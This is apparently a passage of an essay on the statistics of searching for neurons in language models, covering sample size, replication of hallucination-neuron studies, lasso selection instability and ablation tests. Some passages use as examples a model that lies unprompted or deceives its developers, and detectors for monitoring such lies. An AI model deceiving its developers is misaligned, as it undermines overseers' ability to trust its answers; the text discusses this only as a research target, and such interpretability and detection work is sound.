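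Cancer researchers had this problem when searching for genes whose activity predicts a patient's outcome. Different groups studied the same type of cancer and published lists with very few genes in common. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues) reanalysed a single dataset and found that the list depended strongly on which patients were used to choose the genes. Many other lists from the same data would have predicted outcomes equally well. *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany, 2006) calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes.

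In *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012), Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany compared the observed list of top-ranked genes with the true list that unlimited data would give. For six cancer datasets, they estimated that it would take around 1,000 patients for the observed top 1% of genes to include about half of the true top 1%. The studies had used a few hundred at most. Under this model, agreement between two studies takes about twice as much data as agreement with the true list, because both studies' lists contain errors.

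They also showed that the top of a ranking is much more sensitive to noise than the ranking as a whole. In the example with varying effects, 50 examples per class would put three in four pairs of neurons in the right order, but only about 24% of the top 1,000 would belong there. A researcher who checks stability by correlating two complete rankings will therefore overestimate how stable the short list is.

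The figure of several thousand depends on the assumption that true effects follow a normal distribution. Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, proved that the assumptions behind this figure conflict with others that are common in genetics, such as that some pairs of genes are uncorrelated. In a simulation, the recommended check of the assumptions missed severe violations, and the method then overestimated how many samples were needed. The two versions of the example model show how much the distribution matters. When 100 neurons have d = 0.8 and the rest have no effect, 200 examples per class give a nearly perfect list, because a wide gap in effect size separates the two groups. When effects vary smoothly, 3,300 examples per class give 80% agreement.

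A search can produce good predictions even if it selects different features in different samples. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled 1,372 breast cancer samples and built gene lists from separate subsets. Lists built from 600 samples each shared only about 17% of their genes, yet with just 300 samples each, predictions based on different lists agreed for up to 95% of patients. Two lie detectors could similarly agree on nearly every answer while using mostly different neurons. That would be enough for monitoring a model, though they can also agree because they respond to the same confound.

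### Thousands of brain scans

The best-known warning about sample size comes from studies that correlate people's brain scans with traits such as cognitive ability. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used three datasets totalling about 50,000 people, while the typical brain-imaging study had about 25. In their main analysis of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and only 1% exceeded 0.06. With 25 people, the 99% confidence interval for a correlation was ±0.52.

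Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% power required 2,200 people without a correction for multiple comparisons and 9,500 with a Bonferroni correction. In samples of fewer than 500 people, about 5% of significant associations were significant again in a second sample of the same size, compared with 25% in samples of 1,964. Correcting for multiple comparisons lowered the replication rate because fewer true associations could pass the stricter threshold twice.

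Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) show a similar pattern. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* reports average power of about 10% with samples of 30. At that size, 98.6% of significant features had effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset. The paper measured effects with partial eta squared, which behaves like a squared correlation, so a fivefold inflation corresponds to roughly a doubling of d.

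These numbers don't carry over directly to neurons, because many neurons may discriminate much better than a correlation of 0.06 implies. That correlation corresponds to d = 0.12 for two equal groups, for which the formula gives about 4,800 examples per class. Marek and colleagues say small samples can be enough when researchers induce the effect themselves or compare the same person under different conditions, because such designs often produce larger effects and more reliable measurements. A researcher can do both with a language model by getting it to answer the same question honestly and dishonestly.

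In the later debate, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argue in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that predictions combining many brain measurements can replicate without thousands of people. This fits Kim's result, since a combined prediction can be stable even when the individual measurements behind it are not.

### Getting more examples

Brain scans cost about $1,000 an hour, according to Marek and colleagues. Language model outputs are usually far cheaper, so there is rarely a good reason to stop at 20 examples per class when studying a common behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or answering trivia wrongly. The extra effort should go into new prompts and sources. Sampling 50 answers to one existing prompt takes about as much computing time as sampling one answer to each of 50 new prompts, but provides much less information if ρ is high.

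Examples of rare behaviour take more work to collect. If a model lies without being told to in one response out of 1,000, collecting 114 lies takes about 114,000 responses, and somebody has to find the lies among them. An automatic classifier that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would flag about 1,140 of them, ten times the number of real lies, so people would have to check the flagged answers. Elaborate scenarios in which a model might deceive its developers can also take a long time to write, and those written by one person may share a plot or a style.

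When lies are scarce and honest answers are plentiful, the researcher can make up for some of the shortage with more honest answers. A sample of n₁ lies and n₀ honest answers has about the same precision as two equal classes of

2 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₀).

By this formula, 60 lies and 1,140 honest answers are as good as 114 of each. With only 60 lies, no number of honest answers can raise that above 120 of each.

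Pairing can reduce the number of examples needed even more. If the researcher gets one lie and one honest answer to each question and analyses the difference between them, anything that affects both equally cancels out. The required number of pairs is about (1 − r) times the number of examples per class from the earlier formula, where r is the correlation between a neuron's activations on the two answers. For d = 0.5 and r = 0.5, a search of 100,000 neurons would need about 140 questions instead of 276 examples per class. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions.

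More examples reduce random error but don't remove a confound that all of them share. Suppose every lie in a dataset comes from a scenario set in a company, and every honest answer from an everyday conversation. A neuron that responds weakly to business language might separate the two with d = 0.3. Its t would be around 0.9 with 20 examples per class, too low to notice, but around 9.5 with 2,000 per class, which would easily pass a Bonferroni correction for 100,000 neurons.

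Marek and colleagues faced a similar problem with head movement, which systematically distorts brain scans. They kept only children with at least eight minutes of nearly motionless scanning, which left 3,928 in the main analysis, where a looser rule would have allowed 9,753. Someone studying lies could likewise learn more from 100 honest answers set in companies than from another 2,000 everyday ones.

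## Do the same neurons come back? The case of hallucination neurons

In Kim's breast cancer data, gene lists that shared few genes still gave nearly the same predictions. Something similar has happened with neurons that predict hallucination in language models. Several groups have studied the same method of searching for these neurons, so we can tell which of its results hold up when others repeat the search.

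### The original search

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six models for neurons that are more active when a model gives a false answer. They gave each model general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, asking each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the answer.

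The team measured each neuron's contribution to its layer instead of its raw activation. This measure, called CETT, is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output, divided by the length of the whole output. The team averaged it separately over the answer tokens and the other tokens. They then trained a logistic regression to separate the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, including the answer tokens of true responses. They chose this comparison to exclude neurons that respond to any factual answer, or to text in general.

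The classifier minimised

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_m|),

where w_j is the weight on neuron j. The second term is an L1 penalty, and it sets most weights to exactly zero. The team called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. They chose λ to maximise the sum of two numbers, the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's own TriviaQA score with the H-neurons suppressed.

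The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent on equal numbers of true and false answers. The figures in brackets are for classifiers trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

| Model | H-neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
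|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
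| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-neurons did better than the random ones in 23 of 24 comparisons, by 7 to 20 points on the three sets of real questions. The paper describes an advantage in all models and settings, but on questions about invented things, Llama-3.1-8B's H-neurons did worse than both the random neurons and guessing.

Chance is a smaller danger here than in most searches, because with 1,000 examples per class the best null neuron typically reaches only d = 0.2. Selection bias can't explain the results in the last three columns, since those questions weren't used to choose the neurons. But a confound could explain them, because the true and false answers came from different questions. For example, a neuron that responds to obscure subjects might predict errors on all of these datasets.

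### Transfer to other kinds of question

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) used the same kind of classifier on five models with three to eight billion parameters. Their six datasets covered general knowledge, law, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgements and code vulnerabilities. They trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on all six.

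The average AUROC was 0.783 on the dataset used for training and 0.563 on the others. The gap appeared in every model, ranging from 0.16 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.29 in Phi-3.5-mini. Transfer was better between law and science, averaging 0.70 from law to science and 0.72 in the other direction. Even classifiers trained on code averaged only 0.585 on it.

The p-values for detection within each dataset are weaker evidence than they look. Vaddi and Vaddi compared each classifier with only 20 sets of shuffled labels and reported p = 0.000 for 57 of 60 classifiers. With 20 shuffles, the smallest valid p-value is 1/21, or 0.0476. If all 57 had that value, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% would find none of them significant, because its threshold at rank 57 is 0.0475. More shuffles would almost certainly have fixed this, since most of the AUROCs outside the code dataset have confidence intervals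 far above 0.5.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different populations of hallucination neurons, but their datasets differ in format as well as subject. TriviaQA questions need free-text answers, the legal questions have five choices, and the moral and code questions have two possible answers. Most people also wouldn't call a wrong sentiment label a hallucination.

When the format stays similar, a change of subject can matter much less. Cavus and colleagues trained a classifier on TriviaQA in Gemma 3 4B, and it reached an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ, higher than its 0.811 on TriviaQA. Transfer can also fail within one subject. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested hallucination detectors on four medical datasets. In one model, a detector trained on medical exam questions scored 0.722 on questions from the same set and 0.491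 on questions drawn from research abstracts.

Even within a single citation, a classifier trained to detect made-up content in one field can do poorly on the others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained separate classifiers to detect made-up titles, authors, venues, years and document identifiers (DOIs) in references written by Qwen2.5-32B. Each scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field it was trained on but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others.

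Some of Vaddi and Vaddi's transfers scored well below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. In Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements. The test set had 66 examples, split about equally between right and wrong answers, so this score is four standard errors below guessing. That is too far to be chance, even for the lowest of 150 transfers. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret such results as evidence that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another.

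A simpler explanation is that the classifier partly tracks which answer the model gave. Suppose a model often calls safe code vulnerable, so its "yes" answers about code are often wrong, while on moral questions its "no" answers are often wrong. A neuron that is active when the model answers "yes" would then predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions, even if it had nothing to do with hallucination.

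### Repeating the search

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. Detection replicated in both models, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97 on BioASQ, 0.74 to 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.61 to 0.63 on NQ-Open.

The replication's reported gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ are larger than the original ones, but they are calculated differently. The replication's gap is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original is accuracy minus the accuracy of random neurons. A fairer comparison uses the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B classifiers trained on TriviaQA. Gao and colleagues got 77% on TriviaQA, 71% on BioASQ and 71% on NQ-Open. The replication got 71%, 78% and 65% (averaging the accuracy on true and false answers), which is a reasonable match.

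The number of neurons selected did not replicate. Gao and colleagues selected about 35 neurons in this model, while Cavus and colleagues, who used a different penalty and stricter labels, selected 9 or 10. Vankadaru and colleagues also fitted a classifier with an L1 penalty, and it kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons from a single layer. The finding that under 0.1% of neurons predict hallucination therefore depends heavily on the penalty strength λ. It shows that a small set of neurons is enough for prediction, but many others may also carry the information.

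Cavus and colleagues then checked whether the selected neurons were the only ones that could have done the job.

| Training data | Neurons selected | With a close substitute | Bootstrap Jaccard | Also in the L2 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

A close substitute is an unselected neuron whose correlation with the selected one is stronger than 0.7. For the bootstrap column, the team repeated the search on five bootstrap samples of the training data and compared the resulting sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. For the last column, they trained another classifier with an L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights instead of absolute ones, and took the same number of top-ranked neurons.

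The 19 substitutes are hard to interpret because the paper gives no comparable figure for randomly chosen neurons. Most neurons in Gemma may have a close substitute, which would make a unique set of hallucination neurons even less likely.

### Why an L1 penalty picks one neuron from a group

Suppose two neurons always have the same activation. A classifier's predictions then depend only on the sum of their weights. If that sum has to be 1, the L1 penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for ½ and ½. The L2 penalty is 1 for the first pair and ½ for the second, so minimizing it splits the weight equally.

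When the neurons are similar but not identical, the L1 penalty usually favours whichever happens to fit the sample slightly better. The calculation is easiest for the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Let all variables have a standard deviation of 1, let ρ be the correlation between the two neurons, and let c₁ and c₂ be their correlations with the label, with c₁ slightly higher. With half the mean squared error as the prediction error, the first neuron gets a weight of

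w₁ = c₁ − λ.

The second neuron's covariance with whatever the first leaves unexplained is c₂ − ρw₁. It gets a positive weight only if this exceeds λ, and substituting for w₁ gives the condition

c₂ − ρc₁ > λ(1 − ρ).

With c₁ = 0.50, c₂ = 0.49 and ρ = 0.99, the left side is −0.005, so the second neuron gets no positive weight at any λ. Another sample might swap the values of c₁ and c₂, and the lasso would then keep the second neuron and drop the first. With 200 examples, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.01 between two equally good neurons with this correlation, so the search is about equally likely to return either one.

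Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for two equally good proxies for a hidden variable. As the sample grows, the lasso tends to select one of the two, each with equal probability, and then a different, weaker variable before it adds the other proxy. With q equally good proxies, the lasso selects each one about 1/q of the time.

This also explains the low overlap with the L2 list. The L2 penalty spreads weight across a group of similar neurons, so each one gets a small weight and can rank below a neuron that has no others like it.

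The selected neuron still predicts well on new data because it carries nearly the same information as the ones the search dropped. In Gemma, the searches on NQ-Open and BioASQ selected no neurons in common, yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. But its accuracy there was only 54%, so its cut-off between true and false answers did not carry over, even though it ranked them well.

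### Two readings of a Jaccard similarity near 0.47

Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each of their classifiers with five random seeds and found a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.467 (range 0.35 to 0.64) between the sets of selected neurons. They took this as confirmation that the neurons reflect "genuine signal". Cavus and colleagues got 0.47 on TriviaQA and treated it as a warning, because it was below their threshold of 0.7. Two sets of equal size share about 64% of their neurons at a Jaccard similarity of 0.47, and about 82% at 0.7.

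Repeating a search with new seeds is a poor test for signal. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty normally has a single best solution, so a fully converged search with the same examples and λ returns the same neurons each time, even if the labels have been shuffled. Vaddi and Vaddi do not make clear what the seeds changed. If they changed only the order of the calculations, the Jaccard similarity of 0.467 would suggest that the fits had not converged. If they changed which examples went into training, the agreement is more informative, but it needs to be compared with the Jaccard similarity that the same procedure gives on shuffled labels.

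Resampling the data, as Cavus and colleagues did, is a better test because null neurons are rarely selected again. If all 100,000 neurons in the running example were null and the sample was large, the ten highest-ranked neurons in two bootstrap samples would overlap by about 2%. A Jaccard similarity of 0.47 is far above that, so it is evidence of a real association, though the association may be with a confound.

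Cavus and colleagues do not derive the 0.7 threshold. They call their cut-offs "empirical guidelines" and recommend that others work out better ones. The threshold is also stricter for small sets. If one of four neurons is replaced, the Jaccard similarity is 3/5, or 0.6, which fails. A set of ten passes with 0.82 if one neuron is replaced, but fails with 0.67 if two are. Each bootstrap sample also contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so the neuron sets vary more than they would with fresh samples of the full size.

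A value near 0.47 on resampled data is good evidence both that the search finds something besides noise and that it doesn't return a fixed set. A low value wouldn't rule out a signal, because if ten neurons were equally good substitutes for one another, each could appear in only a tenth of the searches.

### Better than random is a low bar

Cavus and colleagues also counted the neurons that their searches on different datasets had in common. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and no neuron appeared in all three sets. They then calculated the probability of each overlap if both searches had drawn neurons at random from all 348,160. It was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the four shared neurons and about 0.0001 for the single shared neuron, an overlap they also call significant.

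That comparison makes overlap look significant too easily. Two random sets of ten and four neurons would share 40/348,160 neurons on average, so even one shared neuron is significant. But a search never draws from all the neurons equally, even when the labels are random. If the researcher doesn't rescale the neurons, for example, an L1 penalty favours those with large values, because they need smaller weights to have the same effect. If only 1,000 neurons had a realistic chance of selection, the two sets would share at least one about 4% of the time, and with 100 candidates, about 35% of the time. Running both searches many times on shuffled labels would show how much overlap the method produces without any real signal.

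Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 recurred most, appearing in Gemma's sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's set for BioASQ. This makes it a good candidate for further tests, but MedGemma derives from Gemma, and the neuron may only be the one usually selected from a group. Cavus and colleagues raised the second possibility but did not test the neuron on its own.

Random neurons are also a weak comparison for detection. Vankadaru and colleagues trained detectors on increasingly large sets of neurons from the best layer of each model. The highest-ranked neurons beat random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and the two performed equally well by about 300. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons reached an AUROC of 0.863, and 500 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.859. Gao and colleagues selected about nine neurons in this model, so their random classifiers also had about nine.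 Their comparison shows that the H-neurons are better than average, but not whether another nine would do as well. A researcher could test that by removing the selected neurons, repeating the search, and checking whether the next set predicts equally well.

In the three medical models that Vankadaru and colleagues tested, random neurons may do well because their activations show which dataset a question came from. The team combined four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74% of the answers wrong in one dataset and 5% in another. Someone who knew only which dataset each question came from could predict its errors with an AUROC of about 0.77, while the detector scored 0.796. Almost any few hundred neurons could be used to recognise an exam question. For Llama-3.1-8B, knowing the dataset would give only about 0.67, so its 0.859 from random neurons is better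 evidence that information about errors is widely spread.

### Searches designed for stability

Changing the penalty can make the selected set more stable. The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) explains that the L2 part makes it select strongly correlated variables together, whereas the lasso picks one of them "fairly arbitrarily". Methods that keep whole groups of correlated variables give longer lists. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) instead covers methods that deliberately keep few members of each group, and defines stability as consistently selecting the same variables in different training sets from the same source.

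Chen and colleagues used an elastic net on the 1,769,472 neurons of Qwen2.5-32B and repeated it on 20 random halves of the data. They kept neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the repetitions and had positive weights. The number of neurons left ranged from 30 for DOIs to 224 for titles. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, no neuron passed the 60% threshold.

They also cite a bound on the expected number of false selections,

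q² / ((2π − 1) × p),

where q is the average number of neurons selected per repetition, π is the required frequency and p is the total number of neurons. With π = 0.6, the bound is below one as long as q is below about 595. It assumes that all irrelevant neurons are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful in a real network, so the shuffled labels are the stronger evidence.

A frequency threshold can also discard real signals. If three neurons are equally good and each search picks one of them, each appears about a third of the time and none reaches 60%. Faletto and Bien demonstrated this problem, known as vote splitting, with ten close stand-ins for an important hidden variable. Many weaker variables were selected more often than the stand-ins. They propose grouping similar variables first and counting how often the search selects any member of the group. For neurons, the resulting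 claim would be about a group that includes neuron 4,146 rather than about that neuron alone.

### What happened when researchers changed the neurons

Several of the teams also changed the selected neurons' activations, to see whether they affect behaviour as well as predict it.

| Study | Change to the selected neurons | Effect | Same change to random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, six models | Multiplied by 0 to 3 | Compliance generally rose with the multiplier | Not reported |
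| Vaddi and Vaddi, three models | Set to zero | Hallucination rate up 0.2 points | About 0 |
| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma on TriviaQA | Set to zero | Accuracy down 2.4 points | Down 1.4 points |
| Cavus and colleagues, MedGemma on BioASQ | Set to zero | Accuracy down 0.9 points | Up 1.8 points |
| Chen and colleagues, title neurons | Set to zero | Correct titles up 6.5 points | Down 16.4 points |

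Gao and colleagues measured compliance in four ways, including how often the model accepted a false premise, gave up a correct answer when challenged, or followed a harmful instruction. Compliance rose by an average of about 3 points per unit of the multiplier in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, with some dips. They concluded that H-neurons promote a general tendency to comply, of which hallucination is one form. Without a test on random neurons, it's hard to know how much of the rise was specific to H-neurons, because tripling the activation of any few dozen neurons might make a model less careful.

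Cavus and colleagues did test random neurons from the same layers. On TriviaQA, suppressing these produced more than half of the drop, leaving a difference of one point. The reported p-values, below 0.001 for TriviaQA and 0.026 for BioASQ, come from comparing suppression with the unmodified model, not with suppression of random neurons. The BioASQ result is also fragile. A change of 0.9 points in 500 questions is four or five answers, and even five changes all in the same direction would give an exact p-value of 0.06. The test therefore probably pooled the five random seeds, which overstates the evidence if the seeds reused the same questions.

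Suppressing hallucination neurons made the answers less accurate. If the neurons make the model more likely to answer when unsure, suppressing them would produce more refusals, which the team's scoring counted as wrong. But doubling the activations also lowered accuracy, by 0.6 points on TriviaQA and 1.9 on BioASQ, which looks more like general disruption.

Chen and colleagues' effects are larger but rest on only about 100 citations per condition. Suppressing the selected neurons worked better than suppressing random ones in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). Vankadaru and colleagues steered selected neurons in 16 combinations of model and dataset and, after correction, found no significant advantage over their controls in any. Some of those tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

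### Which claims survived

Separate teams have reproduced the finding that a few neurons can predict hallucination in different models, and it holds on new datasets when the questions are similar enough to those used in the search. The evidence that these neurons cause hallucination is weaker. Some interventions on selected neurons have changed behaviour more than interventions on random ones, but the differences are small or uncertain, and two teams found no difference.

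Little evidence now supports the idea of a unique set of hallucination neurons. Most of the selected neurons in Gemma have close substitutes, and resampling the same data changes the list. The evidence for a signal common to all domains is also weak, because classifiers often do no better than chance when tested on a different kind of question. A developer could still use H-neurons to flag doubtful answers to short factual questions, but would have to test the detector again for each new use.

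## How to assess a study based on few examples

Several teams searched for hallucination neurons, so a reader can compare their results. But most searches have no follow-up, and the reader has to judge a single paper about one model and one set of examples. Seven questions help with this, and their order matters because a bad answer to an early one often makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. What does the study claim? A claim that some neurons discriminate needs less evidence than a claim about a particular neuron, an effect size or a cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a separate kind of failure when researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example when they report that a probe can read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.
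2. How many independent examples does each class have? The reader should count prompts, documents or authors instead of rows, because every p-value and confidence interval depends on this number.
3. How many neurons and analyses did the researcher search? This determines how good the best chance result will look. Layers, token positions, prompt sets and discarded thresholds all count.
4. Did the researcher measure the chosen neurons on examples that played no part in choosing them? If not, the effect sizes are probably too high, even if the p-values are tiny.
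5. What would noise give? The best answer is the same search on shuffled labels. Without one, a reader can still estimate how many null neurons would pass the threshold and how high the best would score.
6. Do the same neurons come back in new examples? If they don't, there may still be a signal, since similar neurons can replace one another. But the study can't then claim to have found *the* neurons for a behaviour.
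7. If the researcher changed the neurons' activations, did the test use fresh prompts and matched random neurons? Old prompts carry over the luck of the selection, and disabling any very active neurons may damage the model in general.

### One Melville story against one set of imitations

*Atomic Literary Styling* gives enough detail to apply these questions to it. In it, Enkhbayar, who also ran the knockoff search for sentiment latents, looked for the neurons behind literary style in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. He used Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* as the good prose and had GPT-4 write 14,000 words in imitation of it. He cut both texts into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens, 156 from Melville and 153 from GPT-4. He then averaged each neuron's activation over each chunk and ran a t-test on each of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers.

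According to the abstract, these neurons discriminate between "exemplary prose and rigid AI-generated text". This is a claim about two kinds of writing, which matters for the second question.

Noise is the easiest explanation to rule out, so multiple comparisons are not the main problem. If all 32,768 neurons were null, about 1,640 would have p below 0.05, but the paper reports 27,122, or 83%. With this many independent chunks, the best null neuron would typically reach a d of about 0.48, while the paper's strongest neurons have a d of at least 1.4. The paper describes a Bonferroni threshold of about 10⁻⁸ in its methods section but doesn't apply it to the headline count of 27,122. This hardly matters, because a neuron needs a d of only about 0.67 to pass that threshold, and 853 neurons have a d above 1, according to one of the paper's tables.

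The number of independent examples matters, and overlapping chunks are not independent. A story of 14,000 words has roughly 19,000 tokens. Chunks of 512 tokens that overlap by 128 start every 384 tokens, so the story should yield about 50 chunks, not 156. If chunks started every 128 tokens instead, there would be about 145, which is much closer. Neighbouring chunks would then share three-quarters of their tokens, and at most 37 chunks would avoid overlap. Even with 37 per class, the best null neuron would typically reach only about d = 1.0, so the overlap alone doesn't explain the result.

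A more serious problem is that all the chunks in each class come from one source, so the study's claim about literary prose and AI prose is based on one example of each. Any two texts differ in vocabulary, subject, names and punctuation, and a t-test on chunks can't separate those differences from differences in quality.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let ρ be the share of a neuron's variance that comes from differences between texts, with the rest coming from differences between chunks of the same text. If a researcher compares two texts picked at random, with n chunks from each, the typical size of t is

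√(1 + nρ/(1 − ρ))

times what the t-test assumes. With 155 chunks and ρ = 0.13, this factor is about 4.9. About 69% of neurons would then pass p < 0.05, with an average absolute d of 0.45, even if no neuron had anything to do with literary quality. The paper's own table gives an average of 0.45.

Enkhbayar's examples of what the top neurons respond to fit this explanation. Several of these neurons are active on short words such as "said" and "took", or at commas and conjunctions, which are more common in Melville's story than in the imitations. The neurons may well distinguish this story from these imitations. To test whether they also respond to style, Enkhbayar could have compared *Bartleby* with another Melville story, or one GPT-4 imitation with another. If most neurons also differed significantly in those comparisons, a count of 27,122 would be weak evidence about style.

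He didn't make such a comparison, hold out text for measuring the effects, or repeat the search on a second author. He does list the single author and text among the limitations, and notes that the neurons may be specific to Melville's style.

### Figures that don't agree

Readers can check a paper's figures against one another without any new data. Several in *Atomic Literary Styling* don't fit together.

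| Quantity | In the text | In the tables | What a check gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute d | 1.4, in layer 18 | 3.12, in layer 21 | Both can't be true of the same data |
| Average absolute d | About 0.1 | 0.45 | At least 0.18 if 27,122 neurons pass; noise alone gives 0.09 |
| Chunks of Melville | 156 | Not given | About 50 with the stated overlap |
| Most important of the top ten neurons when ablated | Neuron 3,395 in layer 18 | Not among the top 20 | The two rankings differ |

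The average d can be checked against the share of neurons that reach significance. With 156 and 153 chunks, a neuron needs an absolute d of about 0.22 to reach p = 0.05. If 83% of the neurons exceed 0.22, the average absolute d over all neurons must be at least 0.83 × 0.22, or 0.18. An average absolute d of 0.1 is therefore impossible, and is close to what pure noise would produce. The 0.1 could still be correct if it is the average of the signed values, where positive and negative effects partly cancel, and the notation allows this reading.

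The shape of the distribution is harder to explain. According to the paper, the values of d follow roughly a bell curve centred near zero. If 83% of neurons on such a curve had an absolute d above 0.22, about 11,000 would have an absolute d above 1, but the table lists 853.

The text and the tables may come from different runs of the analysis, which would explain why the maximum and the ranking both change. If so, a reader can't tell which run produced the 27,122 neurons or which neurons Enkhbayar ablated.

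### What the ablations found

Enkhbayar also tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes, which many researchers don't do. He set neurons to zero while GPT-2 wrote 250-token continuations of three opening lines from the story. He then scored the continuations on a mix of short words, sentence length and comma density.

Enkhbayar's headline result is that removing 50 neurons from layer 21 raised the style score from 0.793 to 0.997, a 25.7% improvement. He had expected these neurons to support good prose, and he reports plainly that the result was the opposite.

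The full set of results is less striking. The paper describes 20 ablations: the top ten neurons one at a time, six sets of 1 to 50 neurons in layer 21, and four that covered one to four layers. Ten of the 20 lowered the score, including all four in the last group, which lowered it by up to 20.7%. The 25.7% change is the largest among the six sets from layer 21.

The results for single neurons suggest that the score is very noisy. On average, removing one of the top ten improved the score by 8.8%, even though four of the removals made it worse, one by 32.6%. The other six must therefore have improved it by at least 20% on average. It is more plausible that three short passages, with words drawn at random, often differ by that much than that removing one neuron has nearly as much effect as removing 50.

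Enkhbayar also tried the opposite change, multiplying by 2.5 the activations of neurons that responded more strongly to Melville. This increased short words, sentence length and commas, the three components of the style score. Amplifying some discriminating neurons and switching off others therefore both raised the score. Perhaps almost any disturbance to GPT-2 does so. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer would have tested this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

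Enkhbayar's main conclusion is that a neuron can discriminate between two kinds of text without producing either. This is right, although these ablations are weak evidence for it. His further suggestion, that the neurons interfere with literary writing, has little support. *Position* (2026) describes a precedent in earlier work on neural networks. Neurons that respond to a single output class seemed a promising way to understand a network until Leavitt and Morcos reported in 2021 that such neurons damage its performance.

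### Why a discovery score can't predict an intervention

More examples would fix many problems in a small search, but they wouldn't show whether a neuron that discriminates between behaviours also causes them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this for SAE latents.

Suppose two latents, A and B, always have the same activation on natural prompts, and the model's output depends only on B. A's activation predicts the output perfectly, but setting A to zero does not change the output. Another model could depend only on A and produce the same activations and outputs on every natural prompt. A researcher could not distinguish the two models with a correlation, t-test or classifier, however many natural prompts they used, because that requires changing one latent without the other, and natural prompts never do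 that.

The theorem extends this to any score calculated from activations and outputs on natural prompts. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction that they don't take naturally, such scores can't determine the size or sign of its effect without further assumptions about how the model responds. In the experiments, more than 99.9% of a typical steering change lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11. The activations in such a group can vary in at most ten directions, while the models have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at each token.

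A researcher with access to the model's weights has better information, because the model's gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each latent. The predicted effect of setting a latent to zero on a given prompt is

−(activation × slope), summed over the tokens.

This takes one extra pass through the model per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, using 11 tasks such as naming capital cities and adding numbers. They divided 8,828 prompts at random, using 7,063 to choose latents and, after removing ten duplicates, the other 1,755 to measure effects.

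When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Linear probes, which predict the change from how the output varied with the latent's activation across prompts, were correct in 17 to 35% of cases.

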